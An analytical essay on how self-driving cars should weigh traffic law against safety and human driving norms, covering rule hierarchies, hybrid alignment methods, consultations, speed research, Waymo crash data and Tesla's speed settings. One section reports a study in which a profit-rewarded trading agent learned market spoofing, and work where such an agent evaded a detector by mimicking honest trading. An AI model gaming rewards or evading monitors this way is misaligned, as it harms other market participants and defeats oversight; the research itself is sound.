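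NuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. They think engineers should not choose the priorities for safety and liability, which belong in national and global regulations after public debate. Lesser settings, such as the minimum clearance, could come from data on local drivers. They argue that this can never compromise safety, even if the data are malicious, because the safety rules still take priority. This claim seems too strong for clearance. A car that learned from drivers who pass at 30 cm would still rank collisions as worst, but it would have less room for error when somebody opened a door.

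### Combining rules with human data

*HAVA*, a hybrid approach to value alignment (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025), keeps written rules and learned norms in separate parts of the system. In each situation, one part lists the actions that law and safety permit, and another, trained on recordings, predicts the range of actions that people would take. If the agent chooses an action that the written rules forbid, the system carries out the nearest permitted one. The agent may depart from the learned norms, but doing so lowers its "reputation", a number w between 0 and 1 that scales its rewards.

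Let d be the distance between the chosen action and the nearest acceptable one, and τ the distance at which all credit disappears. The action's alignment is

max((τ − d)/τ, 0).

The system calculates this for the written rules and for the learned norms, and calls the lower value δ. The agent's reputation at the next step is

min(w + α(e^w − 1) + 0.001, δ).

Reputation falls immediately after a violation and recovers at a speed that depends on α. Varys and colleagues set τ at 1 km/h, so an agent that drives 0.4 km/h above the acceptable range has an alignment of 0.6 and receives at most 60% of any positive reward for that step.

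The method was tested in a traffic simulator. A car had to cross a junction where a vehicle coming from the north had priority, and it received a higher reward for going faster.

| | Time to cross | Similarity to the "human" data (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| "Human" drivers | 21.7–22.5 s | |
| Written rules only | about 15 s | 3.3 × 10⁻²³⁹ |
| Learned norms only | about 16 s | 1.2 × 10⁻³²¹ |
| Both | about 22.5 s | 0.42 |

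The agent with only written rules drove legally but unsocially, accelerating so abruptly that it got through the junction without having to wait. The agent with only learned norms began to speed, like some of the drivers in its data, and then went through the junction without giving way. The drivers in the data had stopped, so the agent was not imitating them when it failed to give way. The reward favoured speed, Varys and colleagues had switched off the simulator's safety rules for this test, and the loss of reputation was apparently too small to deter the agent.

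The p-values come from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions. Varys and colleagues call a policy aligned if the test finds no significant difference between its driving and the data (p above 0.05) where the two sets of norms overlap, and the policy obeys the written rules elsewhere. A p-value of 0.42 means only that the test found no clear difference. The other p-values are so small that the test probably treated each moment of a drive as a separate observation, although a car's speed hardly changes in a tenth of a second. A bigger limitation is that the "human" drivers were also simulated, using a standard traffic model with varied top speeds and accelerations. The experiment therefore shows that the agent can match a known pattern, which is much weaker than showing that it drives as people do.

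Varys and colleagues also had to find a suitable α. When the agent could recover its reputation in 15 steps, it still crossed too fast, and only a 45-step recovery produced the match. In a simpler grid world, where the social norm was to keep off a lawn, the most direct route across the grass scored 86 at the most forgiving setting and the polite route scored 67. The polite route scored highest only when recovery took at least nine steps. Designers can tune forgiveness this way only if they already know which route they want the agent to take.

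The method also treats any lawful behaviour in the data as acceptable, so it cannot tell considerate driving from lawful but antisocial driving. In the case of the double-parked van, the car's behaviour would depend on whether the developers had written a rule against crossing the solid line. If they had, the car would stay behind the van. If they had left it to the data, and most recorded drivers went round, the car would probably go round too.

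### Where written rules run out

The simulator had one speed limit and one junction, so its rules were easy to write. Real traffic law is less exact. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, point out that British law requires "due care" and "reasonable consideration", so driving at the speed limit in bad weather may still be an offence. British law also forbids driving on the pavement but excuses it for saving life, putting out a fire or meeting a similar emergency, and courts have said little about what counts as similar. The ban is easy to program, but a car can apply the exception only if it can recognise emergencies. Rules can also conflict, as when a driver at a red light with an ambulance behind may have to choose between obeying the signal and making way.

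One remedy is to derive precise rules from examples. In *Symbolic Imitation Learning*, Sharifi and Fallah (2023) described about a thousand highway situations, labelled each as safe or unsafe for a lane change, and used a program to find a short logical rule that fitted the labels. For moves to the right, the rule was that changing lanes is unsafe if the space is off the road or occupied by a vehicle. Anyone can read and check such a rule, unlike a neural network's weights. But Sharifi and Fallah assigned the labels from their own driving expertise, so the rule reflects their judgement.

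Other norms are hard to write as limits because no single act breaks them. In spoofing, a form of market manipulation, a trader places orders to create a false impression of demand and cancels them before anyone can trade. US law defines it as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Placing and cancelling orders are each lawful, and the record of orders does not show intent.

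*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) studied this in a simulated stock market with about a thousand trading agents. Byrd wrote a spoofing trader by hand. It bought shares, placed more bids just below the best price, waited for other traders to raise their bids, then sold its shares and cancelled its own bids. Byrd used its orders to train a detector that examines the last 20 order actions and gives a score from 0 to 1. On about 520,000 test sequences, the detector missed one case of spoofing and raised 36 false alarms.

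Byrd then added a reinforcement learning agent, rewarded it for profit and gave it no examples of spoofing. The agent could buy and sell shares, place low bids and cancel them. It discovered spoofing because that earned the most profit.

| Agent | Detector score | Mean profit | Mean loss of high-frequency traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to place or cancel low bids | 0.000 | $405 | $1,776 |
| Free to maximise profit | 0.755 | $61,764 | $756,587 |
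| Detector reduces its reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | $86,130 |
| Detector alters its choice of action | 0.043 | $21,871 | $83,964 |

Byrd tried two ways of using the detector to discourage spoofing. The first multiplies the reward for a profitable sale by 1 − Θ, where Θ is the detector's score, so a $1,000 profit with a score of 0.9 counts as $100. In the second, the agent multiplies the expected value of each possible action by 1 − Θ before choosing one. Both methods cut the detector score by more than 90% and kept about a third of the profit.

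Byrd concludes that these agents stayed profitable without learning to spoof, but the last column of the table gives some reason to doubt this. They earned roughly 50 times as much as the agent that was unable to spoof, and high-frequency traders lost nearly 50 times as much to them. Some of the difference may come from legitimate use of the extra actions, but the agents may also have found manipulation that the detector misses. Byrd equates spoofing with a high detector score in the study, and acknowledges that the method can inhibit only what the detector recognises. Byrd also cites work by Wang and Wellman in which a spoofing agent learned to escape detection by imitating an honest market maker.

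The profit-seeking agent had no human misconduct to copy, so cleaning its training data would not have helped. A car rewarded for short journeys could discover violations the same way, including ones nobody had thought to forbid.

### When a car may break the law

Chris Gerdes, an emeritus professor of mechanical engineering at Stanford, has worked on this question with Ford, whose corporate policy is always to follow the law. In Stanford HAI's interview *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he says that a self-driving car should obey traffic law unless it has to break the law to avoid a collision. If a bicycle enters its lane and nothing is coming the other way, the car may cross a double yellow line. Gerdes draws on appeal rulings and jury instructions as well as the traffic code, and thinks his view is largely consistent with the law. If there is oncoming traffic, the car owes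 those drivers a duty of care too, so it must do everything it physically can to avoid the cyclist without involving anyone else.

The double-parked van is a hard case for Gerdes's principle because the car can stop safely and does not need to cross the line. On a strict reading, it should wait until the van leaves, even if that holds up everybody behind it. Some traffic codes avoid this result with a written exception. Britain's Highway Code, for example, lets drivers cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle when the road is clear.

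In *How Driverless Cars Think*, a 2018 letter in *Issues in Science and Technology*, two philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University argue that developers can design a car always to drive as safely as possible, or always to follow the law, but cannot guarantee both. A single situation in which the safest action is illegal is enough to rule out that guarantee. They consider it defensible to prioritise safety, prioritise the law or balance the two, but developers must choose.

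While the oncoming car is approaching the van, waiting is both lawful and safest, so the two priorities don't conflict. They may conflict once it has passed. Reed and colleagues cite Goodall's finding that automated vehicles were 4.8 times more likely than human-driven ones to be struck from behind. Suppose a stationary car has a one-in-a-million chance of being hit in each minute, and crossing into a clear lane carries a risk of three in a million. If the van will stay for more than three minutes, crossing is safer, but a car that always obeys the law has to wait and take the higher risk.

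Reed and colleagues want cars to make calculations of this kind. They propose an "ethical goal function", a formula that assigns a value to each way of driving, and would let the car break a rule when doing so gives the highest value. Governments would set the function after public consultation and revise it as evidence came in. Otherwise, they argue, each manufacturer would decide for itself. They concede that nobody has yet supplied such a function. In the van example, a function that counted only physical harm would apply the three-minute threshold, while one that also counted the time of people in the queue would have the car cross sooner.

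Gerdes rejects calculations that weigh one person's life against another's, partly because nobody can instantly predict the injuries a particular crash will cause. This objection is strong when a bicycle swerves in front of the car. It is weaker when the car is waiting behind a parked van, because the car has minutes to compare two small risks and nobody has to be sacrificed. The harder problem there is agreeing on how much delay justifies breaking the law.

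### The Law Commissions' three cases

In 2018, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked whether self-driving cars should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit or edge through pedestrians. The 178 respondents included manufacturers, police forces, charities, law firms and private individuals, so their answers reflect informed and interested opinion more than public opinion. Reed and colleagues analysed the published answers on pavements and speeding.

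| Reason for mounting the pavement | Support among respondents |
|---|---|
| To avoid a collision | A majority, as a last resort |
| To let an emergency vehicle pass | A small majority, at low speed |
| To keep traffic moving | About a third |

A minority opposed mounting the pavement for any reason, because of the danger to children, older people and people with disabilities. Some respondents wanted a human to take over for this manoeuvre. Others would allow the car to do it at walking pace if it could confirm that the pavement was clear. A car can't use the pavement to pass a double-parked van, because a row of parked cars is in the way. But if respondents applied the same reasoning to crossing the solid line, many would allow it to avoid a crash and fewer would allow it to save time. Support might be higher than for mounting the pavement, because crossing into an empty lane endangers fewer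 people.

Some respondents would allow no exceptions to speed limits. They feared that any tolerance would become the new limit, and argued that existing tolerances were meant to allow for inaccurate speedometers and human lapses, which do not apply to a car that measures its speed continuously. Others would let the car briefly exceed the limit, perhaps for five or ten seconds, to finish overtaking safely or to avoid braking sharply where the limit drops. Some also favoured speeding to match other traffic. Nobody supported driving well above the limit, and respondents would not allow speeding just because a passenger asked for it.

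The overtaking exception could apply when the self-driving car passes the van. Suppose the self-driving car has waited for the oncoming car and is now passing the van at the 30 km/h limit, with 20 m to go before it can return to its lane. A second car comes round a bend 50 m ahead, doing 50 km/h. In 2.2 seconds, the second car will reach the point where the self-driving car can pull in, but the self-driving car needs 2.4 seconds to get there. If the self-driving car accelerates to 40 km/h at 3 m/s², it needs only 1.9 seconds.

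Respondents who opposed all speeding argued that a car should never begin a manoeuvre that might require it. Planning software should follow that rule and not pull out with so little road in view, but the rule doesn't help a car that is already on the wrong side of the line because its sensors missed something. Gerdes's principle would permit speeding in that case, since it prevents a collision, and so would a goal function that put safety first. A shield with an absolute speed limit would block it.

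Edging through pedestrians means creeping towards people in the road, expecting them to step aside. Human drivers do this outside stadiums and at busy crossings, and a car that never did it might not move until the crowd had gone. If shoppers kept stepping out in front of the double-parked van, the self-driving car could be stuck behind it even if the opposite lane were empty.

Under Gerdes's principle, the car may not edge forward, because it would be creating a risk of collision to save time. A shield designed for the worst case would also block the move, since any pedestrian might stay put or stumble. To permit it, engineers would have to write down an acceptable chance of touching somebody that is above zero, although human drivers who edge forward accept such a chance without having to quantify it.

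## Matching other traffic, and the effect of a large fleet

Some respondents to the Law Commissions' consultation would let a self-driving car exceed the speed limit to match other traffic. About half of the drivers in the AAA Foundation's survey thought driving with the flow was safer than obeying the limit. If they are right, the speed of the surrounding cars is a safety standard that can conflict with the posted limit.

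### The case for driving like everyone else

Drivers predict each other from experience. When a light turns amber, a driver may expect the car ahead to go through, because most cars at that distance from the light do. If the car ahead is self-driving and stops whenever it can, the driver behind may hit it. The stop would be lawful and the crash would be the other driver's fault, but a car that behaved as people expect would have avoided it.

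Other drivers' behaviour also carries information. Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* describes a video from California in which two police cars weave across a freeway to slow traffic because workers are standing in the road ahead. A Waymo apparently tries to speed past the police cars in the left lane. A car that kept pace with the traffic behind the police would have stayed out of danger without knowing about the workers.

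A cautious car can also obstruct traffic. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, a Wall Street Journal report, Bindley (2025) interviewed a San Francisco passenger whose Waymo once waited several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. Such a wait delays everyone behind the Waymo, and some drivers will pull out to get past. WardsAuto quotes an early version of this argument from the columnist Holman Jenkins, who predicted that a Google car would never manage to turn left, because taxi drivers would learn to exploit its caution.

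These points support some kinds of conformity much better than others. A car that takes its turn promptly at a four-way stop does what other drivers expect and obeys the law. The argument for driving 10 km/h over the limit because everyone else does also depends on the claim that a car is in danger when its speed differs from the average.

### Where the speed-difference claim comes from

The usual source is Solomon's *Accidents on Main Rural Highways Related to Speed, Driver, and Vehicle* (1964), a study for the US Bureau of Public Roads. Solomon compared the accident records of nearly 10,000 drivers with the speeds of ordinary traffic on 600 miles of rural highway in 11 states. Drivers near the average speed had the fewest accidents per mile, and the rate rose for both slower and faster drivers, forming a U-shaped curve. Where traffic averaged 60 mph, drivers doing 40 or 80 were at substantially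 greater risk. In a third of two-car rear-end collisions, the cars' speeds had differed by 30 mph or more, compared with 1% of pairs of cars in normal traffic.

Even in Solomon's data, accidents became more severe as speed rose, and the death rate was highest at very high speeds. Solomon also limited the findings to main rural highways that were not freeways, so they are not evidence about city streets.

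The left side of the curve now looks unreliable. The Federal Highway Administration's *Synthesis of Safety Research Related to Speed and Speed Management* (1998) explains that police, drivers or third parties estimated the speeds of the crashed cars, and they may have been wrong. A bigger problem is that many of the slow cars were probably stopping, turning or joining the road, while Solomon's team measured normal speeds away from junctions.

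Suppose that of 1,000 cars on a road, 10 drive slowly the whole way and 100 others slow down to turn off. The accident records include crashes by all 110 slow cars, but the speed survey counted only the 10 as slow. If all 110 have the same risk, dividing their crashes by the number of slow cars in the survey makes slow driving look 11 times as dangerous as it is.

The Research Triangle Institute tested this on an Indiana highway in 1970, using sensors under the road surface and trained crash investigators. Turning vehicles accounted for 44% of the crashes. With those vehicles excluded, risk hardly varied within 15 mph of the average speed, but vehicles going much faster or much slower still crashed at about six times the average rate. A 1991 Australian study found more crashes among faster drivers and no extra risk among slower ones. A 1990 study of American urban roads did reproduce the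 U-shape, but it again relied on police estimates of speed. *How do speed differences affect road safety*, from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, concludes that more recent studies that exclude manoeuvring cars find a higher risk only for faster cars.

The claim is better supported when it concerns roads instead of drivers. According to SWOV, roads where speeds differ more at the same time and place tend to have more crashes, though the studies are too dissimilar to say how many more. Elvik (2014) reached the same view in *Speed and road safety*. The Federal Highway Administration describes a possible mechanism from the engineer Ezra Hauer, who showed that a car passes others, or gets passed, least often when it travels at the median speed. Suppose five equally common kinds of car travel at 44, 48, 50, 56 and 62 km/h. The number of times a car passes or gets passed is proportional to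 the sum of the gaps between its speed and the others', which is 26 km/h for a car doing 50, 32 for one doing 56 and 40 for one doing 44.

However, passing probably explains only a small part of the danger. In 1996, crashes between vehicles going the same way made up less than a third of all American crashes and 5% of fatal ones. Slowing the fastest drivers would also narrow the spread of speeds, just as speeding up the slowest would.

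Hauer's argument does not support speeding on the city streets that Waymo measured, because the median vehicle there was within the limit. The case for speeding to match other traffic is stronger on a freeway where nearly everyone exceeds the limit, but speeds there are also higher and the likely injuries worse.

### What higher speeds cost

Göran Nilsson, a Swedish traffic researcher who worked on most of his country's speed-limit experiments after 1967, described the relation between speed and crashes with a simple formula. If the mean speed of traffic changes from V₀ to V₁, the number of crashes is multiplied by

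(V₁/V₀)^k,

where the exponent k is larger for more serious outcomes. Nilsson used 4 for fatal crashes, 3 for fatal and serious ones together, and 2 for all crashes that injure someone. The formula is known as the power model, and Nilsson (2004), in *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, tested it on Swedish rural roads. It worked for fatal crashes but underestimated the effect on the number of deaths, since a faster crash can kill more than one person.

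Newer estimates are higher. *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety* (Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues, 2019) combined studies published since 2000 on changes in speed limits or enforcement. Its best estimates of the exponents are 5.5 for deaths and 3.9 for injury crashes.

| Change in mean speed | Fatal crashes (k = 4) | Deaths (k = 5.5) | Injury crashes (k = 3.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
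| 10% lower | 34% fewer | 44% fewer | 34% fewer |
| 10% higher | 46% more | 69% more | 45% more |
| 50% higher | 5.1 times as many | 9.3 times as many | 4.9 times as many |

The last row is only a rough guide, because a new speed limit rarely changes traffic speed by close to 50%. The exponent for deaths also rests on only 18 estimates. Elvik and colleagues preferred 5.5, from roads with initial speeds up to 95 km/h, to 6.7, from all roads, because the higher figure implied that slowing traffic from 125 to 95 km/h would almost eliminate deaths, which they found implausible. City streets may be less sensitive to changes in speed. *The power model of the relationship between speed and road safety*, an earlier review of 115 studies, found smaller effects in urban areas than in rural ones.

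These exponents, too, describe average traffic, not one fast car. Elvik and colleagues studied individual drivers by reanalysing three Australian studies that compared cars in crashes with other cars on the same roads. The relation had the same shape and was perhaps slightly weaker. But as Hauer objected, those studies did not control for the kind of person driving. If fast drivers are also more reckless in other ways, the studies attribute some of the risk from that recklessness to speed, and a careful machine at the same speed would be at less risk than those drivers.

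Faster reactions would shorten the distance a self-driving car travels before it brakes, but not the braking distance, which grows with the square of the speed. Suppose the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s². From 50 km/h, it stops in just under 21 m. If a child steps out at that distance when the car is travelling at 60 km/h, the car will hit the child at about 37 km/h. The Federal Highway Administration cites estimates from the 1990s that 5% of pedestrians died when hit at 32 km/h and 45% at 48 km/h.

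Better cars may even have made speed matter more. Elvik and colleagues suggest that stability control and emergency braking can now prevent a crash at 50 km/h that they could not prevent at 55. Older cars might have crashed at both speeds, so the statistics would not have shown a difference.

### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo has deliberately moved towards driving more like other traffic. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at the company, told Bindley that it had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", which he called necessary for expanding in a city as busy as San Francisco. He said that cars that are too passive become disruptive. electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025) describes cars that hesitate less, pass obstacles more closely and overtake more quickly.

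Ludwick gives the example of a double-parked delivery truck. Drivers should not cross a double yellow line, but they should not obstruct traffic either, and a person stuck behind the truck would go round it. Waymo's cars now do the same. He presented this as a conflict between two road rules, which is a narrower claim than saying that cars may do whatever people do. In rulebook terms, Waymo has ranked the rule against obstructing traffic above the rule against crossing the line.

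Bindley also reports behaviour that is harder to defend that way. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo in September 2025 after it made a U-turn in front of a sign forbidding one. Another Waymo moved off from a four-way stop alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, and seconds later changed lanes without signalling. A pedestrian said a Waymo had started accelerating as soon as he was past its front. One resident had heard from a friend about a Waymo rolling through a stop sign, but Waymo says its cars are designed to stop fully. Ludwick would not discuss particular incidents.

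A few anecdotes cannot show how common such violations are, or whether the new driving style caused them. Waymo had many cars on the road by then, so witnesses would have seen some mistakes in any case. The anecdotes do show how hard it is for people outside the company to distinguish an intended departure from the rules from an error. The driver behind would see little difference between a car crossing a double yellow line, which is working as designed, and one making an illegal U-turn, which presumably is not.

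None of Waymo's stated reasons supports speeding. A car can pull out promptly, take its turn and pass a parked truck without exceeding the limit. The need to avoid obstructing traffic also doesn't justify most of the conduct residents complained about, since signalling a lane change doesn't delay anyone.

### What the crash figures can show

If cautious, lawful driving made a car dangerous to others, the danger might show up in crash statistics. Two recent analyses compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers, and Waymo's cars did better in both.

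The larger one is Waymo's own and covers the 271.3 million miles it had driven without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. For crashes that killed or seriously injured somebody, the reduction is 95%, or about three crashes where average drivers would have had 58. The figures include all such crashes, regardless of fault.

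The other comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles and finds 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than for human drivers. Collision Repair Mag gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, and the study period as July 2021 to December 2024. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) called the study some of the strongest evidence yet that driverless vehicles can outperform people. The researchers did their own analysis, but the mileage and crash reports came from Waymo.

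| City | Injury crashes, Waymo's analysis | Police-reportable crashes, IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |

The Austin result in the second column is based on few miles of driving. Several differences in method could contribute to the gap in San Francisco. IIHS counted minor crashes as well as injuries, and its study covered a different period from Waymo's. Waymo adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police, and raises the human rate to account for them. Without that correction, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would still be large, at about 74% instead of 82%.

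Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes a 2016 paper which calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to prove their reliability on deaths and injuries. Human driving results in roughly one death per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does better. Quartz (2026) adds that analysts object to the data because the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Waymo's human benchmark also leaves out freeways, where the case for matching traffic would be strongest.

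Rear-end crashes bear most directly on the argument for conformity, and they are the type on which Waymo improves least. Waymo had 88 rear-end injury crashes, 48% fewer than the 169 expected of average drivers. For crashes at intersections, the reduction was 96%. Rear-end crashes made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected of average drivers.

In IIHS's data, Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. An average driver is the one in front in about half of rear-end crashes, so the expected 169 crashes would split into roughly 85 in which the driver hit someone and 85 in which someone hit the driver. If the 91% reduction also applies to Waymo's injury crashes, its cars hit somebody from behind about 8 times and somebody hit them about 80 times, which is close to the 85 expected. The estimate is rough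 because it combines two studies with different periods and kinds of crash, but it gives little support to the idea that people run into Waymo's cars far more often than into each other's. Goodall's figure of 4.8 times, which Reed and colleagues cite, may describe earlier and more hesitant vehicles.

Waymo's crash record counts against the strong claim that a careful car is a hazard in ordinary traffic. It can't show that obeying the law made the cars safer, because unlike human drivers they are also never drunk, tired or on the phone, and they have sensors on every side. A low crash rate also doesn't mean that a car obeys the law. SAN's *No driver, no ticket?* reports that driverless taxis in San Francisco got 589 parking tickets in 2024, with more than $65,000 in fines, for offences including obstructing traffic.

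IIHS's data end in December 2024, a year before Ludwick described the more assertive style, so the independent study doesn't cover it. Waymo's own data mix both styles. The company's reduction in serious crashes was 91% over 100 million miles when Bindley wrote and 95% over 271 million miles by June 2026, so there is no sign that assertiveness raised the crash rate. But with about three serious crashes in the whole record, a modest increase would be undetectable. To isolate the effect, Waymo would have to run the same software with two driving styles on the same streets and publish the difference.

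### Drivers behind a lawful car

A self-driving car can also change how people around it drive, as Tett found when she was stuck behind one. Campolettano and colleagues measured only oncoming vehicles to avoid this effect, so their study does not show how large it is.

On a narrow street, even a small share of cars that keep to the limit could have a large effect. If a fifth of all cars do so and are scattered at random, the chance that at least one of the next three cars ahead is one of them is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Drivers behind that car cannot speed without overtaking it. However, they are held to the limit only while they are in the queue. There is no reason to think that Tett stopped fully at the next stop sign she reached alone.

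Lasting change would require people to revise their idea of normal driving, which could make their driving better or worse. Drivers who see many cars travelling at the speed limit may come to regard it as the usual speed. They may also learn that a self-driving car will always give way, and cut in front of it, as Jenkins predicted. Waymo's cars used to let others in so readily that Bindley describes them as the most polite drivers on the road, which would have rewarded anyone who pushed in. Measurements of speeds and gaps on the same streets, before and after such cars arrived, could show whether people did push in more as a result, and would be much better evidence than passengers' stories.

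### One policy in thousands of cars

Human drivers vary, so their mistakes mostly fall on different days and in different places. Cars running the same software share their mistakes.

Suppose each of 10,000 human drivers has a 1% chance of misreading an unusual junction. About 100 will misread it, and if they err independently, the number will nearly always lie between 80 and 120. Now replace them with 10,000 cars running one policy, which has a 1% chance of containing a fault that makes it misread the junction every time. The expected number of errors is still 100, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 10,000. An average crash rate does not distinguish between these two cases until the fault appears.

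This already happens on a small scale. Bindley's report describes two Waymos changing lanes at the same moment in a tunnel, in a zigzag formation. A power cut that knocks out a district's traffic lights puts every car there in the same rare situation at once. The incidents that SAN lists as preceding California's new rules include driverless vehicles sitting in the middle of intersections with broken lights.

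A small exception to the rules is also morally different when a whole fleet makes it. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, point out that human drivers settle conflicts between safety, law and delay case by case, whereas developers must settle them for all their vehicles. They showed 18 experts a self-driving car behind a slow cyclist on a road with double yellow lines. The opposite lane was empty, no lawful place to pass was in sight, and the passenger had a meeting to get to. The experts consistently put safety first and were flexible about the law. A driver who crosses the line in that situation only has to judge one road, but a company that programs its cars to cross has to be right about every such road, including those where a bend or a dip hides an oncoming car.

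Waymo's school-bus recall shows a risk and a benefit of running the same software in every car. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its stop sign out, because children may be crossing. EVMagz's *Waymo robotaxis shift to more assertive driving style confirmed by Alphabet unit* noted that in December 2025 Waymo planned a voluntary software recall over its robotaxis' behaviour near school buses. A fault in shared software can endanger children wherever the fleet meets a bus, whereas a person who drives past a stopped bus endangers the children at that stop. But one update can correct every car, which is not possible with a city's human drivers.

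The recalled cars could have copied drivers who pass buses, but they could equally have failed to recognise the sign, or misapplied a written rule when a bus was on the far side of the road. A software update could fix any of these problems, so the recall is not evidence that the cars learned the behaviour from people. The recall came within days of the reports about assertive driving, but the timing is weak evidence of a link. The cause matters for the remedy because better examples would help with a copied habit but do little if the car never saw the sign.

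### When machines make up the traffic

A rule to match other traffic works differently once many of the other cars follow it too. The following model illustrates this with invented numbers and is not a forecast.

Human drivers exceed the speed limit by h on average. A share p of all cars are machines that drive at the average speed of traffic plus a small margin d. If the average excess over the limit is A, then

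A = (1 − p)h + p(A + d),

because the machines' speed depends on an average that includes the machines. Solving for A gives

A = h + pd/(1 − p).

Let h be 5 km/h and d be 2 km/h. The average excess is 7 km/h when half the cars are machines and 13 km/h when 80% are. At 80%, the machines are driving 15 km/h over the limit, although each is going only 2 km/h faster than the traffic and no human driver has sped up. If the machines keep to the limit instead, the average excess is (1 − p)h, which is 2.5 km/h when half the cars are machines and 1 km/h when 80% are.

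With a limit of 50 km/h and Elvik and colleagues' exponent of 5.5, the change in deaths compared with all-human traffic at 55 km/h would be as follows.

| Share of machines | Mean speed if they drive at the average plus 2 km/h | Deaths | Mean speed if they keep to the limit | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 55.5 km/h | 5% more | 54 km/h | 10% fewer |
| 50% | 57 km/h | 22% more | 52.5 km/h | 23% fewer |
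| 80% | 63 km/h | 111% more | 51 km/h | 34% fewer |

These percentages reflect only the effect of speed. Automated cars that react faster than human drivers and are never impaired by alcohol would crash less at any given speed, so the actual totals could be lower in every row.

The rise would be gradual. Suppose that 80% of cars are machines, that traffic starts at an average of 5 km/h over the limit, and that the machines update their estimate of the average once a month. The average rises to 6.6 km/h over the limit after one month, 7.9 after two and 12.1 after ten. Each step is small enough to pass for ordinary variation, and an engineer could truthfully report throughout that the cars drive within 2 km/h of the traffic.

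A positive margin can arise without anyone choosing it. The 85th percentile speed that traffic engineers use is above the average, so a fleet that aimed for it would have a margin built in. A car that estimated the speed of traffic from the vehicles overtaking it would also overestimate it, since slower vehicles never overtake. If the margin is exactly zero, the average stays at h whatever the share of machines. The machines then preserve the human habit without amplifying it, though the habit would reflect current human driving less and less as fewer human drivers remain.

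In the model, human drivers do not adjust their speed to other traffic. This is probably its least realistic assumption, given how many people say they drive with the flow. Suppose instead that each human driver settles halfway between 5 km/h over the limit and the current average speed. This imitation increases the effect of whichever rule the machines follow. If half the cars are machines, the average excess rises from 7 km/h to 9 km/h under the matching rule, and falls from 2.5 km/h to 1.7 km/h if the machines keep to the limit.

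It also changes the argument about speed differences. In the original model, human drivers go 5 km/h over the limit, so machines that keep to the limit are always 5 km/h slower than people. Machines that add a margin are 4 km/h faster than people when they make up half of the traffic and 10 km/h faster at 80%. A rule meant to keep cars close to the speed of traffic therefore makes them drive faster than the human drivers around them.

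If every car follows the matching rule, the formula has no solution for a positive margin, because every car would have to go faster than the average of cars following the same rule. With a margin of zero, any shared speed would be stable, whether 50 km/h or 70, so somebody would have to set the speed by something other than the surrounding traffic.

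## Whether users may choose to break the rule

A company could instead let the owner decide, by building a car that keeps to the speed limit by default but has a setting for going faster. Respondents to the Law Commissions' consultation opposed letting a passenger order a self-driving car to speed. The question is harder for driver assistance, where the person giving the order is legally the driver. The clearest case is Tesla, which regulators have twice got to back down, over stop signs in the United States and over speed in Europe.

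### A setting for rolling stops

In 2020 Tesla began letting some American customers try a version of Full Self-Driving (FSD) that could roll through stop signs. In early 2022 it filed a recall report on the feature with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator. According to the report, the owner had to enable rolling stops in the settings. The car would then roll only at all-way stops, at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h), and only if every road into the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less. The view also had to be clear, with no relevant moving car, pedestrian or cyclist nearby. If any of these conditions was not met, the car stopped fully.

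Tesla's function in effect relied on the same justification that drivers give for rolling through stop signs. The added danger was probably small if the cameras missed nobody, and Tesla knew of no crash or injury linked to the function. But rolling through was still unlawful, and Tesla conceded in the report that it could increase the risk of a crash. After meeting NHTSA staff in January 2022, Tesla agreed to a recall and disabled the function by software update in nearly 54,000 cars.

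Tesla had to withdraw this behaviour even though the owner had chosen it, a human was supervising, and many drivers do the same thing. The case is a limited precedent because Tesla agreed to the recall and no court ruled on whether a company may sell such a setting.

Removing the setting did not permanently end the behaviour, as the car in Tesla's version 12 demonstration also failed to stop at a junction. Engineers can delete an option written in code with one update, but they have to retrain a network to remove behaviour it learned from recordings.

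### From Sloth to Mad Max

American Teslas also have speed settings. Just Auto lists five modes, from Sloth, which drives below the limit, through Chill, Standard and Hurry, to Mad Max, which exceeds it most aggressively.

A driver who picks a mode is choosing a style of driving and may not know what speed will result. In a complaint filed with NHTSA (2025), the owner of a new Model Y wrote that version 13 of the software had let drivers cap the car's speed at a set percentage above the limit, such as 10% or 15%. The owner said that version 14 had removed the cap from the Standard mode, and that the car now often sped on highways and changed lanes aggressively to pass slower vehicles. This is one person's unverified account, but it comes from a customer who wanted more control over speeding and felt that Tesla had taken it away.

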